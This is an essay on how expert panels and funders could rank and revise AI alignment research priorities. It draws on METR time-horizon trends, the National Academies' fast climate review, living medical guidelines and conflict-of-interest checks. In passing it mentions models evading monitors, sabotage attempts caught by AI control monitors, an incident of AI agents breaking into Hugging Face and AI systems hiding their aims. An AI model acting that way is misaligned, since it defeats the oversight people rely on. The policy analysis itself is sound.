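Agendas can also fail together. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects. Two are monitoring methods that rely on models writing down their real reasoning. Each has a 30 percent chance of working, but they will either both work or both fail. The third is an interpretability tool that doesn't depend on what models write and has a 20 percent chance of working. Funding both monitoring methods gives a 30 percent chance that at least one project works. Funding one of them and the interpretability tool gives a 44 percent chance, or 1 − (0.7 × 0.8).

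A portfolio is a set of projects chosen to work well together, which is different from the top of a ranking. P5, for example, balanced large projects against small ones and quick results against slow ones. But a panel can also use "balance" as an excuse to give everyone a little money, which avoids setting priorities. To prevent that, it should state an amount for each agenda and, as P5 did, say what it would leave out.

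### Could a ranking narrow a young field?

Particle physicists mostly rank machines that teams have spent years designing. Alignment research is much younger, and its best idea may not be on anyone's list yet. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105.

A central ranking could make this worse. If a panel puts a new agenda near the bottom, funders avoid it and students choose something safer. The next panel then sees few results and ranks it low again, so nobody finds out whether the first panel was wrong.

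Some evidence suggests that expert reviewers undervalue new ideas. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to reviewers at a leading US university and compared 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which would be surprising if experts simply favoured their own fields. But they were judging individual proposals, and might be kinder to their field as a whole when it competes with others for money.

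Funders can protect new ideas by keeping some money out of the ranking. P5 recommended a separate fund for small, fast experiments, which would compete with each other rather than with giant detectors. It generally left individual small projects to be judged in later competitions.

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants partly by lottery. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council then draws winners at random from those that pass. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63 percent accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40 percent would accept it for other kinds of grant. Applicants' approval doesn't show that a lottery finds better ideas. A lottery also discards whatever reviewers know about which workable proposals are best, so it makes most sense for cheap, early projects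 about which they know very little.

An alignment funder could reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget for projects based on unfamiliar ideas, although there is little evidence on the right share. The members who ranked the established agendas should not also choose these projects, because they may reject the same ideas again.

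## How can an expert body keep up with evidence that changes within months?

A ranking of research agendas can go out of date before a panel publishes it. The US National Academies usually take six to 18 months to complete a study, and the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of climate reports. AI developers release new models every few months, and a safety method that worked on the old models may fail on the new ones.

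### How much changes during a study?

METR tracks a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds,

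growth = 2^(months / doubling time)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times during an 18-month study, a 32-fold increase. Models that could do a 27-hour task when the committee first met could do an 860-hour one, about five months of full-time work, when the report came out. A six-year climate assessment cycle would span 20 doublings, or about a million-fold growth, though that figure should not be treated as a forecast.

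The 32-fold figure is uncertain. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026), and at that rate they would grow sixfold during the same 18-month study. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. But a 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would still put growth over 18 months anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

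The tasks are also easier to define than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The people whom METR times on these tasks know little about the project beforehand, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner.

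*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A given multiple also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a committee should expect large changes during a study, but it can't use the factor of 32 to predict which safety methods will stop working.

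A panel can also react too fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the new score could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the original forecast. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a panel that had discarded its conclusions in March might have done so for little reason.

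Some of the newest evidence will be unavailable however fast a panel works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR do the study but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but a panel reading the assessment can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions.

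### What do the quick formats leave out?

Expert bodies can publish sooner by covering less, checking less or claiming less. The International AI Safety Report covered less in two short updates issued between its yearly editions, one on AI capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November 2025.

The National Academies can claim less by issuing a rapid expert consultation, which contains no consensus findings or recommendations. Kearney lists one from 2026 on AI and cybersecurity. The Academies announced it by saying that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but could improve security in the long run. A busy official could easily mistake that statement for a committee's agreed finding.

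The UN's scientific panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members and days before a UN meeting on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, which is a good argument for hurrying. But it published the report without the methods and declarations of interest that critics wanted.

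The panel worked even faster on its first brief, which assessed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. It published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, and labelled it an "advance unedited version". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later and does not predict a severe loss of control. But the release also makes the much broader claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and it prints most of one sentence from a member's quotation twice. An editor would have caught the harmless repetition and might have questioned the broader claim too.

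| Product | Time taken | Growth in time horizons at the latest rate | What suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long academy study | 18 months | 32-fold | Timeliness |
| UN panel's first report | Under 5 months | Up to 2.6-fold | Published methods and interests |
| UN panel's brief | About 2 months | 1.5-fold | Editing |
| Academies' 2025 climate review | 41 days | 1.3-fold | Time to vet members and deliberate |

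### The Academies' 41-day climate review

The climate review is the best case for studying the drawbacks of haste, because opponents have spent more than a year looking for faults in it. On 29 July 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Nine days later, the National Academies announced a fast-track review of the evidence. Lowry (2025) wrote in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* that the review would appear in September, in time to inform the EPA's decision.

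The National Academy of Sciences used its own money for the study instead of waiting for a sponsor. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, led a committee of 16 that included experts on public health, extreme weather, climate modelling and agriculture. They published their report on 17 September, five days before the EPA stopped taking comments. They concluded that the 2009 finding was right and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

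The National Academies committee kept many of the usual checks. *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the committee used peer-reviewed papers, earlier scientific assessments and more than 200 public comments, and that more than a dozen outside experts reviewed the draft. The committee saved time by concentrating on evidence since 2009. It could also build on decades of work by other climate panels, whereas a panel ranking alignment research would have far less earlier work to use.

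#### Two congressional inquiries

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry on 3 September 2025, two weeks before the report came out. He called the decision to do the study "a blatant partisan act" and objected to the members' possible bias and the use of private donors' money. In April 2026 the House Science Committee began its own inquiry into how the Academies had formed and funded the study committee and finished the report so quickly. The House committee also complained that the Academies are exempt from many of the openness rules that apply to other federal advisory committees.

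The Academies' speakers had answered some of this when they released the report. They said the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the Academies' advice, and that they had hurried to meet the agency's deadline. The Academies paid for the work from two of their own endowments "to ensure the independence of the project".

The Academies gave Comer nearly 1,500 pages of records, and he used them in a second letter on 28 August 2026. Comer (2026) quotes an internal funding request that listed "the Courts" and Congress among the intended audiences. He also quotes an email to a donor in which Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, described the rival Energy Department report as the work of "a handful of climate deniers".

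Other charges concern the choice of committee members and reviewers. The funding request promised a committee without members who had publicly taken strong positions that might look politically driven, but Comer writes that many members had made extensive public statements in line with the eventual findings. The Academies disclosed two unavoidable financial conflicts, but he says they left out others. The Academies also rejected the scientist Inez Fung as a member because of concerns about possible bias, then used her as a reviewer.

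Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound. Comer argues that the Academies had decided the result in advance, because the press release "announcing the review" called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote dates that release to 17 September, when the committee had finished, and the August announcement does not contain the phrase. Using Fung as a reviewer is also defensible, since a committee can reject a reviewer's comments. However, the Academies have refused to release the records that would explain that decision and the minutes of closed meetings, citing privilege and the First Amendment. They have good reasons to protect deliberations, but without these records outsiders cannot tell whether they applied one standard to everyone.

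#### What did haste cost?

Comer's second letter and the Science Committee's announcement both concentrate on procedure, where the schedule had made the Academies vulnerable, and neither identifies a scientific error in the report. Even if the Academies posted every member's name on 7 August, their usual 20-day comment period would have run until 27 August, after the committee writing the report had held closed meetings on the 20th, 25th and 26th. If someone had pointed out a serious conflict on the last day, the Academies would have had three weeks to replace the member, finish the draft and have it reviewed.

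The lack of a sponsor made things worse. The Academies' president promoted the study and asked a donor for money herself, while privately dismissing the authors on the other side. Speed wasn't the only problem, because a slower study paid for in the same way would have left similar emails.

The Academies were probably right to publish when they did, although the EPA later withdrew its finding. A slower study would have missed the comment period, and it would not have satisfied Comer either, since he objected before he could have read the report. The Academies' mistake was to start choosing members and looking for money only when they already had a deadline.

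The damage can also spread to an institution's other work. In the summer of 2026 President Trump threatened the Academies' funding over educational material about climate change. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Academies then agreed to review how they had produced a separate text, a chapter on climate science. The House Science Committee had already cited undisclosed conflicts in that chapter as a reason to doubt the Academies' safeguards. An alignment panel that is careless with one urgent brief could similarly make its main ranking easier to dismiss.

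### Living guidelines in medicine

Even a report written quickly starts going out of date when its authors stop collecting evidence. If a panel finished a report in six weeks and a funder used it a year later, then at METR's latest rate, time horizons would have grown about 13-fold since the work began. The panel would still need to revise the report, however quickly it wrote the first version.

Medicine faces a slower version of this problem. In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues checked 100 systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. For 23 of them, evidence important enough to warrant an update appeared within two years of publication. For seven, it had appeared before the review was published.

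Some medical bodies now produce living guidelines, a kind of living report. Instead of rewriting a whole guideline every few years, they do the following:

1. Staff repeat the literature search on a schedule, often monthly.
2. They screen the new studies and add the relevant ones to the existing evidence.
3. They compare the result with triggers set in advance, such as a trial that changes the estimated benefit of a drug or reveals a new harm.
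4. If a study meets a trigger, the panel reconsiders the affected recommendation and leaves the others alone.
5. The organisation publishes a dated version that shows what changed.

Readers can see the date of the last search even if nothing changed, so they know whether an old recommendation has been checked recently.

Julian Elliott and colleagues argued in 2017 that a living review is worth the trouble only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the answer. Questions about alignment research meet all three conditions.

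In September 2021, the World Health Organization used its living guideline on Covid-19 drugs to recommend an antibody treatment, casirivimab-imdevimab, for some patients. A year later it strongly advised against the treatment, because laboratory studies suggested that it no longer worked against the Omicron variants then circulating. The original trials had been sound, but the virus had since changed. An AI monitoring method could fail in the same way if new models behaved differently from the ones researchers had tested.

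#### How often do recommendations change?

Most medical recommendations last longer than that one. Laura Martínez García and colleagues reported in 2014 that, of 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines, about 92 percent were still valid after one year and 78 percent after four.

Recommendations based on stronger evidence tend to last longer. Also in 2014, Mark Neuman and colleagues checked whether 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines were kept in the next edition. About 80 percent were. The figure was about 91 percent for recommendations based on several randomised trials and 74 percent for those based on expert opinion. A ranking of alignment research would rely heavily on opinion and cover a field that changes faster than cardiology, so it would probably need revising more often than either study suggests.

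Continuous searching takes a lot of work. Rohit Borah and colleagues examined 195 medical reviews in 2017 and found that they took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, with about five authors each. Only about 3 percent of the papers found in the initial searches ended up in the reviews. At that rate, if an alignment panel's monthly search found 1,000 papers, staff would have to screen them all to find 30 relevant ones. Australian specialists updated their national Covid-19 guidelines every week at first, but few organisations could sustain that outside an emergency. A panel would do better to keep a few important findings up to date than to promise continuous updates on everything.

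### What goes out of date quickly, and what lasts?

Findings about what AI can do go out of date fastest. For example, the Academies' 2025 committee on biology judged that AI tools could not yet design a new virus, but researchers narrowed that gap about six months later. Tests of a safeguard can go out of date just as quickly, because they depend on the model the safeguard is supposed to control.

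The reasons for preferring one agenda to another should change more slowly than the evidence. A government that cares twice as much about preventing a remote catastrophe as about saving money this year is unlikely to reverse those priorities because a company releases a new model. Rules about who can vote and what to cut first if the budget shrinks should also change slowly. The history of recombinant DNA supports keeping these separate from the parts that need frequent updates, since NIH soon relaxed its containment rules but kept the basic framework for decades.

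| Part of the report | When to reconsider it |
|---|---|
| What current models can do | Every few months, and after a surprising result |
| Whether a safety method works on them | When an important new model appears |
| The ranking of agendas | Before each main funding decision |
| Criteria, weights and decision rules | Every few years, or when the funder's aims change |
| Who judges | At the end of fixed terms, or when a member's interests change |

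A decision rule will go out of date quickly if it depends on one benchmark. By May 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a panel had promised to reopen its ranking "when a model passes 20 hours on METR's tasks," it would have had to decide whether an unreliable measurement counted. A better rule would describe the ability that matters, such as running a research project for several days without help, and let testers choose the best current way to measure it.

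Separating the criteria from the findings would save time, because members who have already agreed on the criteria can update a capability finding without reopening the argument about how much a catastrophe matters. It would also limit the damage when somebody finds a mistake in a quick update, because the update would not have changed the ranking procedure.

### Setting review dates and triggers

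A panel can time its reviews to funding decisions instead of revising its ranking every time the evidence changes. If a government awards most of its alignment grants each April, the panel could finish its review each February. Changing the ranking in July would have little effect on money already committed, and research teams can't drop one agenda and learn another every three months. If the panel misses a February review, the funder should treat the old ranking as expired.

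Triggers are for changes that can't wait until the next review date. Suppose AI control ranks first partly because monitoring systems catch 95 percent of sabotage attempts in tests. The panel could agree in advance to reconsider that ranking if the figure falls below 80 percent on a new model. The BMJ's Rapid Recommendations project, which responds to medical studies that could change practice, aims to publish advice within 90 days of the new evidence. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold in 90 days, which is much easier to manage than a 32-fold change.

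Too many sensitive triggers would waste the panel's time. If staff tracked 20 findings and each had a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given quarter, they would expect one false alarm per quarter. Requiring a second independent test with the same error rate would cut the chance for each finding to 0.25 percent, or about one false alarm every five years across all 20. Two tests that share a flaw would help much less. For a very dangerous ability, a single result could justify an urgent check by staff, who would convene the full panel only if the second test confirmed the result.

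Written triggers also protect the panel from interested parties. Without them, a funder who dislikes a ranking can keep asking for "updates" until the order changes, or a developer can announce an impressive unpublished result just before a vote. The panel should therefore decide beforehand who checks whether a result meets a trigger, and choose someone with no stake in the agendas concerned. The same triggers should apply to successes and failures. A panel that reopens its ranking when a favoured method succeeds, but waits for the next review when that method fails, will be biased toward the method even if every update is accurate.

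## What procedure would suit setting priorities for alignment research?

No government or funder has tried the full procedure below. Most of its ten steps have been used or tested in medicine, particle physics or laboratory experiments, and the UK's Alignment Project already uses a few of them. To see how much time and money the steps would take, suppose that a government and several donors want to spend £30 million on alignment research over a year. They appoint ten voting members, who take four months to rank the competing agendas. At METR's latest estimated rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would slightly more than double in those four months.

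### The ten steps

#### 1. Pool the money and publish the question

A donor who pays a panel directly can shape its question or threaten to withdraw funding. To prevent that, the donors pay into one fund for several years before the panel meets, and none can earmark money for an agenda. The fund then publishes the question and takes comments for three weeks, much as the US National Academies take comments on provisional committees.

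Governments, charities and AI companies have already pooled £27 million in the Alignment Project, but getting them to commit for several years is harder. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute said in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that applications for the next round would open that summer. It now says on its project page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Negotiating a longer commitment would take months, and some donors would refuse to give up control.

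#### 2. Let developers' staff testify but not vote

Voting members can't be current employees, shareholders or paid consultants of an AI developer. Company researchers instead testify about what they tried and what failed, and later check the draft for factual errors. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this arrangement. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but no staff of large developers among its writers.

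The best evidence for the rule comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, where advisers with ties only to the company under review were somewhat more likely than other members to back its drug. The panel would lose some inside knowledge under the rule, although it could still invite a specialist to attend for the hardest subjects.

The Alignment Project gives companies a larger role. Its coalition of funders includes Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

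#### 3. Publish itemised declarations

A list of affiliations can leave out the most important tie. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) lists Jaan Tallinn under the Future of Life Institute, but he was also an early investor in Anthropic. A better disclosure form would have separate lines for shares, grants, computing credits and early access to models, with the source, date and rough value of each.

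Disclosure forms need a separate line for credits because researchers may not think of them as money. In August 2026 the developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models and suggested some research directions in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). A professor who accepted might honestly tell a panel that no company had paid them.

Declarations of interest would also help the Alignment Project. One of its first 60 grants went to LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, and he sits on the project's advisory board, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). The advisory board may not have helped choose the grants. The institute's announcement mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but not how anyone handled Bengio's connection to LawZero.

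Readers may not know how much to discount a member's views because of a declared tie, so the declarations are mainly useful for enforcing the voting rule and for the check described below. The panel will lose some good candidates who refuse to publish their finances.

#### 4. Fix the criteria before anyone names an agenda

People tend to choose standards that suit the candidate they already prefer. In a 2005 study, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One had street experience and the other formal education, and participants tended to rate whichever the man had as more important. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicants' genders.

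The alignment panel would likewise agree on its criteria before listing the agendas. The criteria might be each agenda's chance of producing a usable method, the benefit if it does, and the difference that extra money would make. This protection is weaker than in the experiment, because alignment researchers already know the agendas and can guess which criterion helps their own. The funder should therefore set the weights.

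Criteria chosen early can also be poor. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking what $10 million would achieve in two years put slower and more expensive research at a disadvantage. The panel could allow itself to change the criteria once before scoring begins, provided it publishes the reason. The Alignment Project has tried setting criteria in advance for individual proposals. It told applicants that it would judge relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

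#### 5. Score privately, discuss, then score again

Each member scores every agenda alone and writes down any evidence the others may not know. Staff circulate the scores and the evidence without names. The members then discuss them and score the agendas again in private.

This step makes it harder for a famous member to start a cascade, and it brings out facts that only one person knows. The student groups that missed the best candidate show why sharing those facts matters, and Delphi groups have usually beaten a simple average of first answers. In AI safety, O'Brien and colleagues have tested only the first half of this step, since their 53 experts scored once and never discussed the results.

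With eight agendas and three criteria, each member would give 24 scores per round, and each score takes some reading. The panel should keep the first-round scores to compare with later ones. If scores converge after a discussion that produced no new evidence, members may have followed the majority.

#### 6. Publish the spread and any dissents

The report lists all ten members' final scores for each agenda, without names, so a minister can see whether seven members or all ten put AI control first. Members who reject the ranking can sign a dissent, and the fund pays them for the days they spend writing it.

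The spreads can also show a bias in the method. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the five areas with the closest agreement all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection, while the widest disagreements tended to be about building safety mechanisms. A panel that favoured areas of agreement would therefore fund work on measuring dangers ahead of work on reducing them.

Publishing has a cost for members, because in a group of ten, colleagues may guess who gave their work a 2.

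#### 7. Pay outsiders to argue against the draft

Three or four outside reviewers check whether the report's reasoning is sound, as ordinary reviewers do, but they must also make the best case for a different ranking. The panel publishes their case with its reply. This guards against assumptions that all ten panel members share.

In a 1986 experiment with business students, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that someone who really disagrees stimulates better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. So the fund should hire critics who already doubt the draft, including one who thinks the panel is worried about the wrong dangers. This would add perhaps three weeks, and a clever critic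 can make a good ranking look bad. None of the AI bodies appears to have tried hiring such critics.

#### 8. Allocate under three budgets, with a reserve

Particle physicists ranked their projects under two budget scenarios that both assumed growth, but their actual budget then shrank. The alignment panel should plan for budgets of £20 million, £30 million and £40 million, stating what each agenda would get and what to cut first.

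At each of the three budget levels, the panel sets aside a tenth of the money for new ideas and for agendas that divide its members. Someone who did not vote on the ranking decides how to spend this reserve. The panel has to debate a separate plan for each level, and many of the projects funded from the reserve will fail.

#### 9. Write the revision triggers in advance

The panel lists the results that would reopen part of the ranking and names who will check for them. This guards against both letting the ranking go stale and pressure to reopen it because it is unwelcome. Living medical guidelines use such triggers, but nobody seems to have tested them on a ranking of research priorities.

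Today's AI bodies publish updates, but none appears to have announced in advance what would trigger one. The panel would need staff to watch for new results all year.

#### 10. Audit the choices

Two or three years later, outside auditors check whether the funded teams delivered, whether their methods still work on current models, and whether the panel's scores predicted either result. The AI Security Institute plans to do part of this by having its own staff compare each Alignment Project team's final report with the agreed outcomes. That will show whether teams did what they agreed to do, but not whether the institute chose the right teams.

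To find out, auditors also need to follow rejected proposals. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which leaves 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded for comparison. Some of those teams will have found money elsewhere or changed their plans, so the comparison would be rough.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported in 2015 that, among more than 130,000 NIH grants, those with better scores from expert reviewers tended to produce more citations and patents. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the proposals that had scored in the top fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. If alignment reviewers are similar, a panel can probably tell strong research agendas from weak ones but not reliably rank the strong ones.

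### Checking the scores for capture

The scores from step 5 and the declarations from step 3 allow a simple test. Suppose three of the ten members come from one laboratory, which could be a university group or a nonprofit, since developers' staff don't vote. All three score agenda C at 9 and the other seven score it at 5, so its mean is 6.2. Everyone scores agenda D at 5.8, which puts C ahead.

Staff then recalculate the means without the three:

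mean without the group = (n × M − k × G) / (n − k)

where n is the number of members, M is the mean for the whole panel, k is the size of the group and G is the group's own mean. For C, this gives (10 × 6.2 − 3 × 9) / 7 = 5.0. D stays at 5.8, so the order reverses.

Coincidence is unlikely, because if employers had nothing to do with the scores, there would be only one chance in 120 that all three 9s came from that laboratory. Bias could explain the scores, but the three may instead have run an experiment that the others haven't seen, or the laboratory may have hired them because they already believed in C. A close ranking is also easy to reverse. The staff could put D ahead by removing any one of 22 of the 120 possible groups of three members.

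The panel should ask the three for their evidence rather than delete their scores. If the other seven find it convincing and raise C from 5 to 6, C leads even without the laboratory's scores. If they don't, the panel should publish both orders and tell the funder that C's lead depends on scores from one employer's staff. The funder could then treat the two agendas as tied or pay for a test that might show which should rank higher.

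Staff should repeat the check for members who share a funder or a supplier of computing credits. They should name those groups before seeing any scores, because anyone who tries enough groups will find a reversal. The check can't detect a preference that the whole panel shares. If all ten members depended on the same donor, staff would have nobody to compare them with.

Peter Lurie and colleagues recounted votes at the Food and Drug Administration without the members who had conflicts of interest, and no majority changed. No AI body appears to have published a similar check.

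### How today's AI bodies compare

| Step | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooled money, published question | Published scope, no research budget | Published scope, no research budget | Published mandate, voluntary donations | Both, with developers among the donors |
| 2. No votes for developers' staff | No votes, but staff help revise the text | Staff only review drafts | Four members work for large technology companies | Funders, including developers, may score proposals |
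| 3. Itemised declarations | Affiliations only | Affiliations only | Members disclose, but not to the public | None published |
| 4. Criteria fixed first | None published | Does not rank research | None published | Yes |
| 5. Private scores, twice | No | No | No | Reviewers assess proposals; scores unpublished |
| 6. Spreads and dissents | Neither | Advisory panel may record dissents | Report would record a refusal to sign | Neither |
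| 7. Critics of the draft | Participants comment | Outside experts comment | No opposing team announced | Final assessors are independent of staff who coach applicants |
| 8. Several budgets, reserve | No | No | No | No |
| 9. Revision triggers | New edition after a year | Yearly, plus updates | Yearly, plus urgent briefs | None published |
| 10. Audit of funded work | No | No | No | By the institute's own staff |

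The first three bodies don't fund research, so some of the gaps are reasonable. Steps 3 and 6 would suit all four and take little effort.

### Are there enough independent experts?

The voting rule could exclude so many people that the panel ends up with members who don't understand the work. The InterAcademy Partnership argues against rigid rules for this reason. It judges each case separately, since a connection that is unacceptable on one panel may be desirable on another, and relies on the nominating academy to know each nominee's circumstances.

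Rough arithmetic suggests that a fixed rule is still practical. About one in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited took their survey. If the same share accepted a seat, the panel would need about 100 eligible candidates to fill ten places, or a sixth of the estimated 600 technical workers in AI safety. A seat takes much more time than a survey, but the fund could pay members for that time, and some members could come from neighbouring fields such as computer security and statistics.

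The rule would leave few active researchers eligible if it also excluded everyone with a developer's grant, credits or model access, so researchers should declare those ties on the form instead. Judging ties case by case also has a weakness, because the field is so small that the people judging a tie often have the same one.

### Could members cheat with their scores?

One dishonest score can change a close result. In the example above, suppose one of the seven prefers D and lowers their score for C from 5 to 0. C's mean falls from 6.2 to 5.7, just below D's.

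Dropping the highest and lowest score for each agenda would stop this. C's mean would then be 6.0 whether that member was honest or not. But two members acting together could still get around the rule, and it would discard an honest 0 from the only member who knows that a method has failed. The panel should therefore publish the mean with and without those scores and require a written reason for any extreme score.

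No scoring rule can completely prevent tactical voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards it, unless the rule lets one person decide or excludes some options from the start.

### Who gave ten experts the right to decide?

Oweke warns that a scientific body completely cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them. Morse and colleagues would have given the UN panel a council of 40 member states to approve its experts and main report, because governments pay more attention to work they took part in. They also proposed a civil society council that could comment on drafts. Their argument is stronger for a ranking than for a review of evidence, because a ranking guides how public money is spent and depends on somebody's values.

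The procedure leaves those values to elected ministers, who approve the question, the total budget and the weights on the criteria. They can depart from the ranking if they explain why in public. Citizens could advise on the weights. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides which treatments the health service should pay for, set up a council of 30 members of the public in 2002 to advise on such value judgements. Nobody knows how well public advice would work for a danger as remote and technical as AI systems that hide their aims. Politicians should not edit the experts' scores, because the published spread would then no longer show what the experts thought.

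### What if the best evidence is secret?

Developers have a fair reason to withhold some results, because details of how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker or a rival. But if a panel ignored all secret evidence, it might fund a method that every large laboratory had already abandoned.

Members could score the agendas on public evidence first, then read the confidential material and score again. The report would show how the scores changed. For example, the score for AI control might rise from 5.5 to 7 after members saw one developer's unpublished results. Readers would then know how much of the ranking depended on evidence they couldn't check, and the funder could hold back the extra money until an outsider had repeated the tests. Members would have to sign confidentiality agreements, which a developer might later use to discourage criticism, so the fund's lawyers should write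 them.

### Would one expert programme manager do better?

Some research agencies give one expert a budget instead of convening a panel. Regina Dugan, a former head of the US defence research agency DARPA, and her deputy Kaigham Gabriel made the case for this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2013, crediting DARPA's success to ambitious goals, temporary teams, and independence in choosing and running projects. Its programme managers usually stay for only a few years, so they have a reason to hurry and no long career at the agency to protect. They can also stop a failing project without asking a committee.

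A manager can back an idea that would rank low on reviewers' average score. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, and found that its programme directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer loved them. This shows that managers choose differently from a ranking by average score, but it doesn't show that their choices turn out better.

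Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made this kind of bet on AI safety. It gave David Dalrymple, a programme director, £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues disagreed more about verifiable systems than about any other area in their ranking, so a panel that averaged its scores might never have started such a programme.

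The same freedom makes a manager easier to capture. A developer needs to persuade or hire only one person, and nobody else's scores are available to compare with the manager's. A manager who spends five years on one approach also has an intellectual commitment at least as strong as any panel member's.

The choice depends partly on the size of the fund. If the ten steps cost £500,000, which is only a guess, they would take 1.7 percent of a £30 million budget but 25 percent of a £2 million one. A small fund should hire a good manager and publish the manager's interests and reasons. A large fund could use the panel for most of its money and let a manager spend the reserve.

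### Would several rival funders do better?

In *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu argue that science needs many ways of funding research rather than one improved method that everybody adopts. One of their ideas is a funder that picks the proposals reviewers disagree about most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and others, already works a little like this. Its process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them like.

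Having several competing funders gives a rejected idea another chance. If each of four funders has a 60 percent chance of overlooking a good proposal and they judge independently, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Competing funders can also decide quickly. The Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, is giving out about $10 million for work on how smaller powers can make AI safer. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, it promises final decisions within eight weeks. That money is for policy work and related projects, but an alignment funder could copy the timetable.

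The 13 percent figure holds only if the funders make mistakes independently. AI safety funders share advisers and get much of their money from a few technology fortunes, so four of them may overlook the same proposal for the same reason. Researchers also have to write four applications, and no single funder is responsible for an agenda that all of them neglect.

Pooling money in step 1 could make this worse. If every donor joined the same fund, the panel would depend less on any one of them, but researchers the panel turned down would have nowhere else to apply. Governments should therefore pool the money for one panel's budget and leave other funders outside the pool, with different advisers and no obligation to follow the panel's ranking.
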